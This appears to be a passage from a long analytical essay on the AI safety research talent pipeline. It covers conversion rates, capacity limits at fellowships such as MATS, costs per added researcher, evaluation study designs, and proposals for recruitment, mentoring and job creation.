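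The number of research fellows supports Clay's worry. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, while the 2025 growth analysis implies that technical posts had been growing by only about 100 a year. Some fellows will go to universities or repeat a fellowship, and hiring may have sped up since, but many will probably have to do something other than full-time safety research. Programmes have begun to respond to this. Besides the Generator Residency, SPAR added projects in field-building, communications and organisational work in August 2026, as *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* describes.

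### Effects on counts of leaks

Late entrants can hide how many people drop out. Suppose 1,000 people take an introductory course and 100 people enter research programmes. Dividing the second total by the first gives a conversion rate of 10 per cent. But if 60 of the 100 never took the course, only 40 of its participants entered a programme, and the true rate is 4 per cent. Similarly, in American science degrees, students switching in replaced most of those who left, so the total stayed fairly stable even though many students moved.

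Moves to other roles, by contrast, can make a leak look larger. If 60 of those 100 fellows publish, 25 take policy or operations jobs in AI safety and 15 leave the field, counting only those who publish as retained gives a loss of 40 per cent instead of 15 per cent.

Some people do more than one fellowship, so adding up the programmes' alumni lists would overstate the number of people trained by at least 23 per cent. Clay's 647 people must have filled at least 799 fellowship places, counting one place per person, plus another for each person who had done a fellowship before and another for each who did one after.

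The number of people counted as lost also depends on the date of the count. According to MATS, 61 per cent of fellows were working full time on AI safety within five months of its 2024 extension, and another 22 per cent were doing some related work. The rest would count as lost then, although any of them might have found a safety job a month later. A programme can avoid most of these errors by following named individuals for several years and recording where each started, what job they hold and whether they still publish.

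## How a change at one stage affects the number of new authors

If every stage has room for everyone who is ready for it, the number of new authors is the number of people who start, multiplied by the conversion rate of each later stage:

new authors = people who start × c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Suppose 1,000 people start reading about AI safety. Of these, 20 per cent take a course, 50 per cent of those finish it, 10 per cent of the finishers enter a research programme, and 60 per cent of those publish. That gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 new authors.

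Raising any one of these numbers by a fifth raises the result by a fifth, to 7.2. The effect is the same whether entry to research programmes rises from 10 to 12 per cent, publication rises from 60 to 72 per cent, or 1,200 people start reading instead of 1,000. So the stage that loses the most people is not necessarily the best one to improve.

A stage with a low rate has more room for improvement. Entry to research programmes could in principle rise tenfold, while publication can rise by at most two-thirds. But if most people who never enter a programme do not want to do research, persuading two more in every hundred to enter could be harder than helping 12 more fellows in every hundred to publish.

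Improving an early stage adds fewer authors when many people enter the pipeline later. If 60 of 100 fellows never took an introductory course, a fifth more course graduates would add only 8 fellows, a fifth of the 40 who did take one. If a fifth more fellows published, the number of authors would still rise by a fifth, because everyone has to pass that stage.

### When places are limited

The formula fails at any stage with a capacity limit. The number of people who pass there is the smaller of the number who are ready and the number of places.

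MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 applicants to its summer 2026 round. The table assumes that all 126 accept and that 60 per cent of them publish a paper or preprint. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports rates of 59 to 77 per cent for rounds 5 to 8, so 60 per cent is near the bottom of that range.

| Change | Applicants | Fellows | Publication rate | New authors |
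|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,203 | 126 | 60% | 76 |
| 20% more applicants | 2,644 | 126 | 60% | 76 |
| 20% more places | 2,203 | 151 | 60% | 91 |
| 20% higher publication rate | 2,203 | 126 | 72% | 91 |
| 20% more places and a 20% higher publication rate | 2,203 | 151 | 72% | 109 |

Extra places and a higher publication rate each add about 15 authors. Extra applicants do not add places, so they only lower the acceptance rate, from 5.7 to 4.8 per cent.

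Losing some applicants would also make little difference. Mentors ranked 189 people for the 126 places. If a fifth of all applicants had never applied, and mentors had ranked the same share of the rest, they would still have ranked about 151 people. MATS would have struggled to fill its places only after losing a third of its applicants. Many people can therefore drop out early in the pipeline without reducing the number of authors this programme produces, although some of them might have published by another route.

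More applicants can still change who gets in. For a rough estimate, suppose ability follows a bell curve, MATS's judgements explain a quarter of the variation in it, and the extra applicants are as good as the rest. Choosing from 2,644 people instead of 2,203 would then raise the fellows' average ability by about 0.04 standard deviations. Even if ability alone decided who published, the publication rate would rise only from 60 to about 62 per cent, which would add about two authors.

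The gain would be smaller if the extra applicants were weaker, which seems likely when interest grows quickly. The organisation that runs SPAR reports that applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months (Kairos, 2026). Many more applications seemed to be lower quality, and the number of strong ones grew more slowly.

Recruiting a few exceptional people would do more, but the effect is still limited. A typical fellow has a 60 per cent chance of publishing, so replacing one with someone who is certain to publish adds only 0.4 of an author on average. About 38 such recruits would be needed to match the effect of 25 extra places.

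All this applies only while places are scarce. If a programme has empty places because too few applicants meet its standard, each additional good applicant can fill one, and the original formula applies again.

### How able the next 25 people would be

The table assumes that the 25 extra fellows would publish as often as the first 126. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list, so it could have filled the extra places without admitting applicants whom no mentor wanted. But the people on the list had ranked lower than the fellows, and some were probably less able.

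On the same rough assumptions, the next 25 people would be about a quarter of a standard deviation less able than the average fellow. If ability alone decided who published, about half of them would publish, adding 12 or 13 authors instead of 15. The difference is small because selection is so imprecise. MATS's analyst wrote that "fine-grained ranking within the top quintile is largely guesswork".

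Evidence from outside MATS is similar. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites a senior researcher who rated how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers had seemed at first and how promising they seemed later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. Of the two people who did best, one had initially seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

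A shortage of mentors could reduce the number of new authors more than a shortage of talent. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organisations needed. They said there were too few senior people to supervise juniors, and that each could take on only a few before the quality of supervision fell. If MATS gave its existing mentors 20 per cent more fellows and the publication rate for everyone dropped from 60 to 50 per cent, 151 fellows would produce 76 authors, the same number as before. MATS could avoid this by accepting some of the many mentors it turns away, but they might be less good at helping fellows publish.

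Some of the 25 would have published without a place. If 60 per cent of the new fellows published, but 30 per cent would have done so anyway through another programme, a university or independent work, the places would add only 7 or 8 authors. For the same reason, the table does not show how many papers by the first 126 were written because of MATS.

Raising the publication rate adds authors without the need to find more people. But a programme could get from 60 to 72 per cent by giving fellows easier projects or encouraging them to post unfinished work, which would add 15 authors with much less benefit to the field.

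After a first paper, the number of research jobs is also a limit. If organisations have jobs for 40 of the 76 new authors, increasing the total to 91 authors does not create more jobs. Similarly, when the budget for research grants is fixed, a strong new applicant displaces whoever was just above the cut-off, so the funded work may improve but the number of funded researchers stays the same.

### Cost per added researcher

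Two changes that add the same number of authors can cost very different amounts. Figures are available for several programmes, but they measure different outcomes.

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course cost about £440 for each of its 342 students, or roughly £150,000 in total. BlueDot believed that 20 of them were working on AI safety only because of the course. By that count, the course cost about £7,500 for each person it redirected, a little over $9,000 at that year's exchange rate.

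For AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year, of whom 5 to 10 per cent would become researchers because of the camp. The organisers had proposed annual budgets ranging from $60,000 to $300,000. The cost per researcher is $12,000 with the lower budget and rate ($60,000 ÷ 5) and $30,000 with the higher budget and rate ($300,000 ÷ 10).

These are the two middle estimates. The most optimistic combination gives $6,000 and the most pessimistic gives $60,000. Including all of Arb's conversion rates, from 1.6 to 20.8 per cent, would widen the range to about $2,900 to $187,000.

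Arb compared these costs with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for building skills, which averaged $53,000 a year. That figure equals the cost of an added researcher only if every recipient needs exactly one year of training, becomes a researcher, and would not have become one without the grant. Arb chose this assumption to favour the grants. If only half of the recipients met the last two conditions, the cost would be $106,000.

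When raising money for the 2026 MATS programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The cost per published fellow is then $68,000 if 60 per cent of the additional fellows publish, or about $82,000 if only half do. If 60 per cent publish but half of those would have published without MATS, each additional author costs $136,000.

| Spending | Calculation | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
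| BlueDot's 2022 course | £440 × 342 ÷ 20 | about £7,500 | A person who works on AI safety, in any role, because of the course |
| AI Safety Camp, lower middle estimate | $60,000 ÷ 5 | $12,000 | A new researcher who would not have entered the field without the camp |
| AI Safety Camp, higher middle estimate | $300,000 ÷ 10 | $30,000 | The same |
| Skill-building grant | Average annual rate | $53,000 | A year of training |
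| Extra MATS place | $40,800 ÷ 0.6 | $68,000 | A fellow who publishes, whether or not MATS was the cause |

BlueDot's figure is the lowest partly because it counts people in any role. If half of the 20 did research, the cost would be about £15,000 per researcher. Some of the 20 may also hold jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, in which case the course changed who works in the field without making it larger.

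The programmes also build on one another. If a person discovers the field through BlueDot, tries research at AI Safety Camp and writes a first paper at MATS, the field has paid for three programmes and gained one author. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that programmes at different stages complement each other. When they compared paying about $40,000 to create a new researcher with paying $80,000 to fund an existing one for a year, Kidd similarly objected that a funder cannot get experienced researchers without first training new ones.

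Someone also has to pay for the research that follows training. If a company or government employs the new researcher, a charitable funder pays only for the training. If the training costs $30,000 and the same funder then supports the researcher for three years at $80,000 a year, the funder spends $270,000 in total.

Costs are easier to compare within a single programme. Twenty-five extra places at MATS would cost about $1 million, or about $8,000 for each of the existing 126 fellows. Extra help that raised those fellows' publication rate from 60 to 72 per cent would therefore be better value than extra places if it cost less than $8,000 per fellow. This assumes that the extra places would produce 15 authors. If they produced only 12 or 13, the help could cost nearly $10,000 per fellow and still be equally good value.

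#### Converting everything into research years

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned models that compare programmes using a common unit, the "quality-adjusted research year". The models estimate how many years of research a programme adds, then adjust for the type of researcher, their ability, how relevant their subject is and how soon they do the work. A programme that produces two excellent researchers can therefore score higher than one that produces five average ones.

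The results depend heavily on judgements about these adjustments. In the discussion below Holton and Yagudin's study, one of the two tried converting the camp's results into research years. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of research each, $1 million bought 333 research years. A reader pointed out that the Center's models discount research by 20 per cent for each year of delay and count an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. With a rough allowance for both, the figure fell to about 75. A three-year delay before the new researchers started would halve that, even with the same number of researchers and the same camp cost.

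The preference for early research matters most when comparing students with professionals. With a 20 per cent annual discount, one research year now is worth about six research years in eight years' time, when today's third-year undergraduates might be finishing a PhD. To someone who thinks research becomes 20 per cent more valuable each year, perhaps because there will be more advanced AI models to study, a research year now is worth less than a quarter of a research year then.

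The Center acknowledges that the work of politicians or lobbyists has no value in its unit, and it calls the models a starting point for discussion. The models' estimates range from 4.7 research years per $1 million for one student fellowship to 29,000 for a $5,200 social event at the NeurIPS conference. A gap that wide is a reason to check the assumptions behind the estimates before using them to divide a budget.

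### Why the published rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the figures for separate programmes does not give a rate for the whole route. In June 2024, 50 per cent of BlueDot's participants submitted a project. MATS made offers to 5.7 per cent of applicants in summer 2026, and perhaps 60 per cent of its fellows publish. The product of these three figures is 1.7 per cent, which is not the share of BlueDot participants who become authors.

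The formula works only if each rate is measured among people who passed the previous stage. MATS's 5.7 per cent is measured among everyone who applied to MATS, many of whom never took BlueDot's course. Many people who finished the course never applied to MATS, and some joined other programmes or published without one. The 1.7 per cent is calculated as if every course graduate applied to MATS, and it excludes every author who took another route.

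The publication rate has the same problem. Suppose 40 of 100 fellows completed an introductory course and 20 of them publish, while 40 of the other 60 publish. The overall rate is 60 per cent. Applying that rate to the 40 course graduates would predict 24 authors instead of 20.

Repeat applications cause another error, because an acceptance rate covers only one round. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants told MATS they had applied before. Someone who applied three times, with a 5.7 per cent chance each time, would have about a 16 per cent chance of at least one offer.

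People also don't always take the stages in order. One of AI Safety Camp's organisers, replying to Kidd below Holton and Yagudin's study, rejected the pipeline model, writing that the camp's participants are at very different points when they join. One person, for example, led a project one year and joined another as a participant the next. The organiser saw this as lending expertise to a project that could use it, not as a step back. But in separate programme records, that person could appear as two people at different stages.

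### Following one group from first contact

A study could measure the whole route by following everyone in a group from their first encounter with AI safety, whatever they do next. For example, researchers could enrol everyone who attends an introductory talk or signs up for a newsletter during one year. They would need each person's consent and a permanent identifier to link that person's records across programmes.

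The records would have to include:

- when each person first encountered the subject, and any earlier research experience
- each course or programme they applied to, including rejections and withdrawals
- whether they started and finished
- their first and later publications, with papers, preprints and forum posts listed separately
- their work after one, two, three and five years, and their reasons if they stopped

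With this information, researchers could calculate each conversion rate for the same people and multiply the rates correctly. They could also count people who skipped a stage or returned to one. To study late entrants who first encountered AI safety in another way, they would need a second group, perhaps drawn from researchers in neighbouring subjects.

Estimating precisely what share of people eventually publish would require following a large group. If the share is 1 per cent, following 1,000 people would produce about ten authors, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. With 10,000 people, it would run from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

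Researchers would not need all 10,000 to answer surveys, since many jobs and publications are visible online. Kairos recently used an AI agent to look up its past participants' careers, checked the results by hand, and found about 80 people in full-time AI safety jobs. Looking up rejected applicants in the same way would make the results much more informative.

Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants that several organisations can share. It hopes the database will eventually help track the effects of field-building programmes. But people can opt out, and those who have left the field might be especially likely to. The database would also miss readers who never apply for anything, so it could cover only the later part of the route.

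#### Measuring what a programme adds

Following one group would show where people leave, but not what would have happened if a programme had admitted more of them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* proposes comparing narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants, which can help to answer that question. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. If applicants who scored 71 got in and those who scored 69 did not, the two groups were probably similar beforehand. A jump in later publication rates between them would then suggest that the programme had an effect.

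This design measures the effect on people near the cut-off, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for more places. It would not show how much the programme helped its strongest fellows. It also needs a clear cut-off. Mentors make the final choices at MATS, so comparing the last people admitted with those on the waiting list might be more practical. Detecting a difference between publication rates of 60 and 45 per cent would require about 170 people in each group, roughly the waiting lists from three rounds the size of summer 2026.

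Programmes collected their application scores to choose participants, not for research. The same proposal therefore advises programmes to get fresh consent or document another legal basis for using the data, and to remove names before the analysis.

Medicine has a precedent for a matched comparison. *A matched cohort examination of publication rates among clinical subspecialty fellows* compared 70 doctors who took a research training programme with 70 similar doctors who did not, counting publications five years after they began their fellowships. The doctors who took the programme published significantly more, though matching cannot rule out that they were keener on research to begin with.

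Random selection would remove that doubt, and a programme can use it while still choosing applicants carefully. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised evaluations of social programmes, describes a trial in *Randomization’s capacity for flexibility*. It designed the trial with Pursuit, a New York organisation that trains low-income adults for technology jobs and has a competitive application process with several steps. A research programme could similarly admit its clear first choices, then fill the last places by drawing lots among the other applicants whom mentors considered suitable.

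Any of these studies would take years. Among people who first encountered AI safety in 2027, researchers could measure in 2029 how many had entered research programmes within two years, but many of the group's first papers would not appear until later.

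## Proposals for where to intervene

Field-builders have proposed four main ways to produce more AI safety researchers: reaching more people early, guiding people between stages, enlarging research programmes, and creating more jobs for those who finish them. Many people support more than one. But improvements at earlier stages may not produce more researchers if programmes are full or jobs are scarce.

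### Reaching more people early

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal argues that field-building is badly underrated, and that many of the people METR, Redwood and similar organisations now hire would do more good by founding field-building projects. Bergal reasons that a researcher who persuades an equally able friend to join the field for life almost doubles the impact of their own career. The argument holds only if able people are fairly easy to persuade. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on a team of 11 that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and funds MATS, BlueDot and many university groups.

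BlueDot Impact takes a similar view. In October 2026 it published a post urging people who excel at technical work to recruit and train others instead. Both organisations know the subject well, but BlueDot runs courses and the other funds this kind of work, so each is judging its own activities.

Bergal's main evidence is a survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2023, the one 80,000 Hours cites. It asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list of options. The table shows some of the answers from 329 people.

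| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The survey selects on the outcome, because nearly everyone in it had already joined the field or looked likely to. Even if all 82 people who named a university group had joined the field because of it, the survey would give the same result whether the groups had 4,100 members (2 per cent of whom joined) or 41,000 (0.2 per cent). A funder deciding whether to pay for more groups needs to know the percentage who join, and how many similar students join without a group.

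Some of these students were probably interested already. Max Nadeau, who now makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, had worried about human-level AI since high school, but told Bergal that finding the AI safety community at Harvard had made a real difference. An organiser at another university reports that more than 95 per cent of the new undergraduates who ask to do research with the group have already had some contact with technical research.

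The low figures can mislead too. Someone who read Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong might name him and not the site. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS began only in the winter of 2021–22. Bergal also warns that Coefficient Giving found some respondents through field-building organisations, and that being questioned by a funder may have reminded respondents of the programmes it funds. The survey is good evidence that university groups often feature in the histories of people who stay, but it doesn't show that a group is six times as effective as LessWrong.

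The best support for early outreach from other fields comes from Wikipedia, where many readers never learn that they can edit. A talk or a student group may similarly help by telling people about programmes they don't know exist. But people can edit Wikipedia as soon as they learn that it is open, whereas those who hear about MATS must compete with more than 2,000 applicants. Early outreach therefore adds the most authors when it finds people who are better than the current applicants, or who can work without a place on a programme.

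Bergal's advice on methods is more specific than the survey. A few books, blogs and videos have had enormous influence, but most people who make such work should expect a small audience. Programmes and events can change careers even if they are not exceptional, perhaps because meeting others at the same stage makes a career change seem realistic. Bergal would like to see retreats where students meet professionals, large conferences for newcomers, and programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area for people in mid-career. The last of these would help people who enter the field late.

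### Guiding people between stages

Several people who told Bergal about their careers described small pushes at particular moments. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said students in Harvard's AI safety group had kept prompting them to apply for things. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a call with 80,000 Hours as an undergraduate and got introductions to people in the field, some of whom Nanda already knew but had never thought to contact. A personal grant relieved Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the research organisation Apollo, of the worry that moving into AI safety would be financially irresponsible.

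Bergal describes these stories as cherry-picked, and they do not include people who received the same encouragement and left anyway. But the stories suggest that lack of ability is not the only thing that stops people, and that some of the help they need takes little effort to give.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes several ways to help applicants after a rejection. Programmes could list similar schemes open for applications, and tell people who met the standard that they were rejected only for lack of room. They could let one another's best rejected applicants go straight to an interview. They could also share candidates' details more often, since many application forms already ask for permission. The reasoning is that similar programmes have different criteria, so an applicant who does not suit MATS may suit Constellation's Astra Fellowship in Berkeley.

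Referring suitable applicants whom one programme rejects to another adds researchers only if the second programme has room. Suppose one fellowship turns away 15 suitable people, and another has filled 25 of its 30 places. Referring the 15 could add five fellows. If the second fellowship is full, referrals only change who gets in. Żurek found that many technical fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have room for, despite very low acceptance rates, so at least some referrals could fill empty places.

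The grantmaker who became serious about AI safety after seeing a job advert suggested that employers could include links on how to enter the field in every rejection letter. Coefficient Giving's rejection gave the grantmaker detailed feedback but no such advice. The grantmaker relied instead on links from a former classmate, and thought they would probably have done nothing further without those links.

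A list of links may not be enough to help newcomers. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, which draws on conversations with professionals interested in AI safety, reports that even the 80,000 Hours job board, filtered by seniority, was hard for a newcomer to use. It concludes that people need guidance from someone who knows the field well. That takes an hour or more of an experienced person's time for each newcomer, and such people are scarce.

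Advice can also help someone decide not to join. One of Bergal's readers had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to retrain for AI safety, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should do so. A reply described how Kairos worded its decision emails to point some applicants towards other careers while reassuring those who might take a rejection too hard. If the applicants pointed elsewhere leave for work that suits them better, higher attrition would be a good result.

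Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, ran two preregistered randomised trials of careers advice, one of a one-hour advising call and one of a nine-week online course. The organisation read the results as tentative evidence that both services helped, but warned that methodological problems ruled out firm conclusions. The calls resembled those that 80,000 Hours offers, so an AI safety organisation could copy the trial design and also count applications and publications.

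The Wikipedia trials support the same conclusion, since an invitation to ask experienced editors questions kept more newcomers active and a game-like tutorial did not. The situations are only partly comparable, because a new editor can use a helpful answer straight away, while a well-advised applicant still has to win a place. Advice is more likely to increase the number of authors when people can take the next step without anyone's approval, such as by finishing a blog post or repeating a published experiment.

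### Adding mentors, places and research managers

A programme that turns away capable people could grow, but it would have difficulty finding supervisors for the extra fellows. The organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 said the same shortage of supervisors makes them hire people who need almost no supervision. Junior researchers then struggle to get the experience they would need to supervise others.

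Research managers could ease the shortage of mentors' time. Suppose a mentor has six hours a week and each fellow needs two, so the mentor can take three fellows. If a manager provides one of those two hours, helping with plans, deadlines and writing, the mentor can take six. A manager with 20 hours a week could support 20 fellows, ten more than the same mentors could have supervised alone. This assumes that a manager's hour is as useful to a fellow as the mentor's hour it replaces, which nobody appears to have measured.

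Research managers are also hard to find, but more people could do the job. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a great research manager does not have to be a great researcher. One university group already has its experienced student organisers do this work and says outside mentors then need to give little time.

However, 80,000 Hours notes that field-building jobs lead to fewer opportunities outside AI safety than research does, and usually pay less than technical work. One of Bergal's readers proposed a kind of insurance for people who leave a good job to start a field-building project. If the project failed and they could not find other decent work, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. This would cost at most $120,000 to $300,000 per person, and the reader expected most people to find a job within months.

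Research on science careers offers only modest support for adding fellowship places, because students who do undergraduate research may have been more likely to stay in science anyway. Undergraduate research is very similar to an AI safety fellowship, but afterwards an undergraduate can usually continue the same degree, while a fellow has to find a job or a grant.

That difference is the main argument against just adding fellowship places, since Żurek's forecast of more than 2,000 technical fellows for 2026 already far exceeds the number of new technical posts. Unless the extra fellows go on to universities or start organisations, more of them could publish a first paper but few would publish a second. American forecasters in the 1980s made a similar mistake when they called for more science graduates without estimating how many scientists employers would hire.

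Żurek thinks governance fellowships with unfilled places may be struggling to find applicants who meet their basic requirements. If so, funding more places there would achieve little. A funder would need to ask each programme how many suitable applicants it turned away, and whether a lack of money, mentors or office space was the reason.

MATS's interviewees disagreed about what a fellowship should be for. Some said that three months is too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would leave fellows little time for research. The shorter format might help more people into jobs while lowering a programme's publication rate.

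### Adding jobs and funding after programmes

*80,000 Hours says we need more people* asks how a field can be short of people when every advertised role seems to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. The field may instead be short of openings. If so, a funder could do more to increase published research by paying for jobs, grants and doctoral places than by training more people to compete for the existing ones.

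The available counts of openings fit this view. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected the 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6 per cent) were open to early-career applicants, while 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. If each junior role stayed open for three months, the eight organisations would advertise about 16 junior roles a year.

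The snapshot leaves out the leading AI companies, universities, and every organisation without a machine-readable list of vacancies, as well as jobs that employers fill through their contacts. It therefore can't show how many fellows will find work, but the number of missing jobs would have to be very large to close the gap between 16 advertised junior jobs and more than 2,000 fellows.

Applicants and employers may describe the market so differently because research jobs attract more qualified applicants than other jobs do. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* reports that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract only a few. 80,000 Hours gives the example of IAPS, a policy institute, where one round of a fellowship drew thousands of applications but a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified ones. On this evidence,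 the case for creating more jobs is strongest for research, and new operations jobs could go unfilled.

Ismaili's second set of interviews, *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, found that research positions could stay unfilled for months despite hundreds of applications, and that some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One candidate from a large technology company described hiring faster by making an offer to the first applicant who meets every requirement. This would suit an organisation whose work suffers badly from a vacancy, but it is risky for a team of five, which one bad hire could disrupt.

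Better information about candidates might let employers take more chances. According to MATS, organisations trust their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a respected colleague, more than publications. They suggested that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor of qualities such as research judgement, speed and independence. This would cost little and might help good fellows whose projects had failed, although mentors who like their fellows may give everyone high marks.

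#### Why money may not be enough

An organisation with money to hire may still lack a senior researcher with time to supervise. MATS also found that some large organisations could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them. A donor can't remove either obstacle just by giving more money.

The field also needs people to decide which work to fund. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, that they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that they often lack the time to fund promising opportunities. One of Bergal's readers expects people who have grown rich at Anthropic to give much more money soon. The reader argues that the field would then be short of good people and projects to fund, which would strengthen the case for recruitment and training.

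Former fellows can also create jobs. In an earlier response to the complaint that there were too few jobs for its alumni, MATS pointed out that some alumni's projects were attracting funding and hiring people. Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS. If ten of every hundred fellows started five organisations between them, and each organisation hired six people, they would create 30 jobs. But new organisations also need money and experienced managers, so they compete with existing ones for both.

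The strongest support for this proposal comes from the history of American science. As university growth slowed in the 1970s, a much smaller share of science graduates went on to a PhD. People in both fields choose careers partly by the jobs available after training. But a fellowship takes a few months and a PhD several years, so the number of AI safety researchers could respond much faster to new jobs, and could also exceed the available jobs sooner if funding stopped.

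### Whether people who start now will arrive too late

AI agents now write whole program features on their own, and some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that how they work had completely changed in three years. This raises a question about any training that takes a long time. One of Bergal's readers guessed that half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability. The reader expected AI to match the best human experts around 2028 and would already give less priority to the early stages of the pipeline.

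The length of training matters a great deal. If AI overtakes human researchers at the end of 2029, someone who starts training in January 2027 will have two years for useful research if they need one year of training, and none if they need three. An experienced engineer who needs six months will have two and a half years.

Bergal replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students, and thought the argument was convincing mainly for school pupils. Another reader said that some school pupils start doing useful work just as quickly. These are impressions of successful people, and other cases are slower. Hobbhahn received a book about superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015 and began AI safety research in 2022. An organiser of a university group thought that an undergraduate with no research experience usually needs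 at least three years to get into an organisation that does good research.

AI tools may also shorten training. Beginners once needed months to learn to program an experiment, but they can now have a model write the code, as BlueDot tells its project participants to do. One person discussing Bergal's essay argued that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute when models can fill the gaps, and that able newcomers will already be using models.

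However, the tools do not help everyone equally. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers notice and correct bad program design by AI, while juniors often accept it and produce code that someone has to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. The tools can therefore help newcomers reach a first project sooner without helping them get a job sooner. Newcomers must still learn enough to judge the output, because otherwise an employer could use another AI agent to direct the AI agents.

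People also disagree about how much of a newcomer's value comes from research. One participant in the same discussion thought that very little does, and that people in AI safety do the most good by helping others understand the risks or by making it easier for governments and companies to cooperate. The first reader accepted that the timing argument is much weaker for policy and communications. But that answer does not help a programme that exists to produce researchers.

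*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends research that people may not have time to finish. It argues that a future AI system could take up the incomplete work, and that without such work people would have to rely more on the system's own judgement about what to study. The argument supports publishing early and clearly, since an AI system can continue a project only if somebody has written it down. It gives less support to training people who won't have produced even an incomplete idea by the time AI systems can take over.

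If AI will soon overtake human researchers in AI safety, helping a fellow finish a paper this year is worth more than interesting a school pupil in the subject, and experienced late entrants become more valuable too. The case for adding places is less clear, because it depends on whether they go to beginners or to people who can start at once, such as experienced physicists. Nobody knows when AI will overtake human researchers, though, and if it takes longer than expected, a field that had stopped recruiting beginners would have few people ready.

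### Adding people to capabilities work

Training people to study AI safety also teaches them how advanced AI works, and some will use that knowledge to make AI more powerful. MATS has called this a real and important concern, along with the risk that rapid growth fills the field with people who are naive or defer too much to others. MATS's alumni figures suggest that relatively few go into capabilities work, but the harm also depends on how much each of them does.

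A programme that sends eight people into safety for each one it sends into capabilities is still harmful overall if one capabilities researcher does as much harm as ten safety researchers do good. One defender of field-building thinks a programme would break even if it added just one safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers. The two assumptions differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between them.

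Safety research can also speed up capabilities without anyone changing jobs. A method that makes today's systems more reliable also makes them more useful, which helps companies sell them and build the next ones. Critics worry that such methods may work well enough to encourage wider use and then fail on much more capable systems. Others reply that so much money and talent now goes into AI that a few more researchers will hardly change the pace of progress, and that people would be less prepared for the risks without a movement concerned about them.

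One critic supports field-building programmes that move people into places that reward helping others see the situation accurately, and opposes those that move people into places that reward building more powerful AI. By that test, the value of creating more jobs depends heavily on the employer. A safety post at an AI company may lead to papers as good as those from a post at an independent organisation that evaluates models, but a person at the company can more easily drift into capabilities work.

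### A few excellent researchers or many

The four proposals all aim to increase the number of people who get through. Some people in the field think who gets through matters much more than how many do. 80,000 Hours describes talent as "heavy-tailed", meaning that the best people are far more productive than their peers. In March 2026 David Demitri Africa argued that, as AI makes research easier to carry out, senior researchers who are good at choosing a direction become more valuable. He wanted the field to stop funding people who mainly implement others' ideas and to invest in these senior researchers and the tools they need.

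Employers told MATS that they currently want "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. MATS concluded that the field might gain more from producing people who set agendas than from adding people to existing ones.

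Those people are hard to identify in advance. Suppose one applicant in 50 is exceptional. A programme that chose 100 fellows at random would admit two exceptional people on average, and one whose selection tripled their chances would admit six. To admit about six more without improving its selection further, the second programme would have to double in size and supervise roughly 94 other people. That could be worthwhile if those 94 did useful research, but it would be a poor use of scarce mentors if most did not.

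MATS's application data show that early judgements predict later performance only weakly, which is an argument for admitting more people and seeing who does well. Buck Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS and Redwood Research were two different philosophies of how to increase technical AI safety research. He thought it very unclear which was better, though MATS looked "at the very least competitive". His view of MATS carries some weight because he runs Redwood.

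The two approaches also depend on each other. Adam Kaufman joined Harvard's AI safety reading group, met Shlegeris at one of its retreats, did MATS at Redwood and now works there. A small organisation can be extremely selective partly because larger programmes have already given people like Kaufman a chance to show what they can do.
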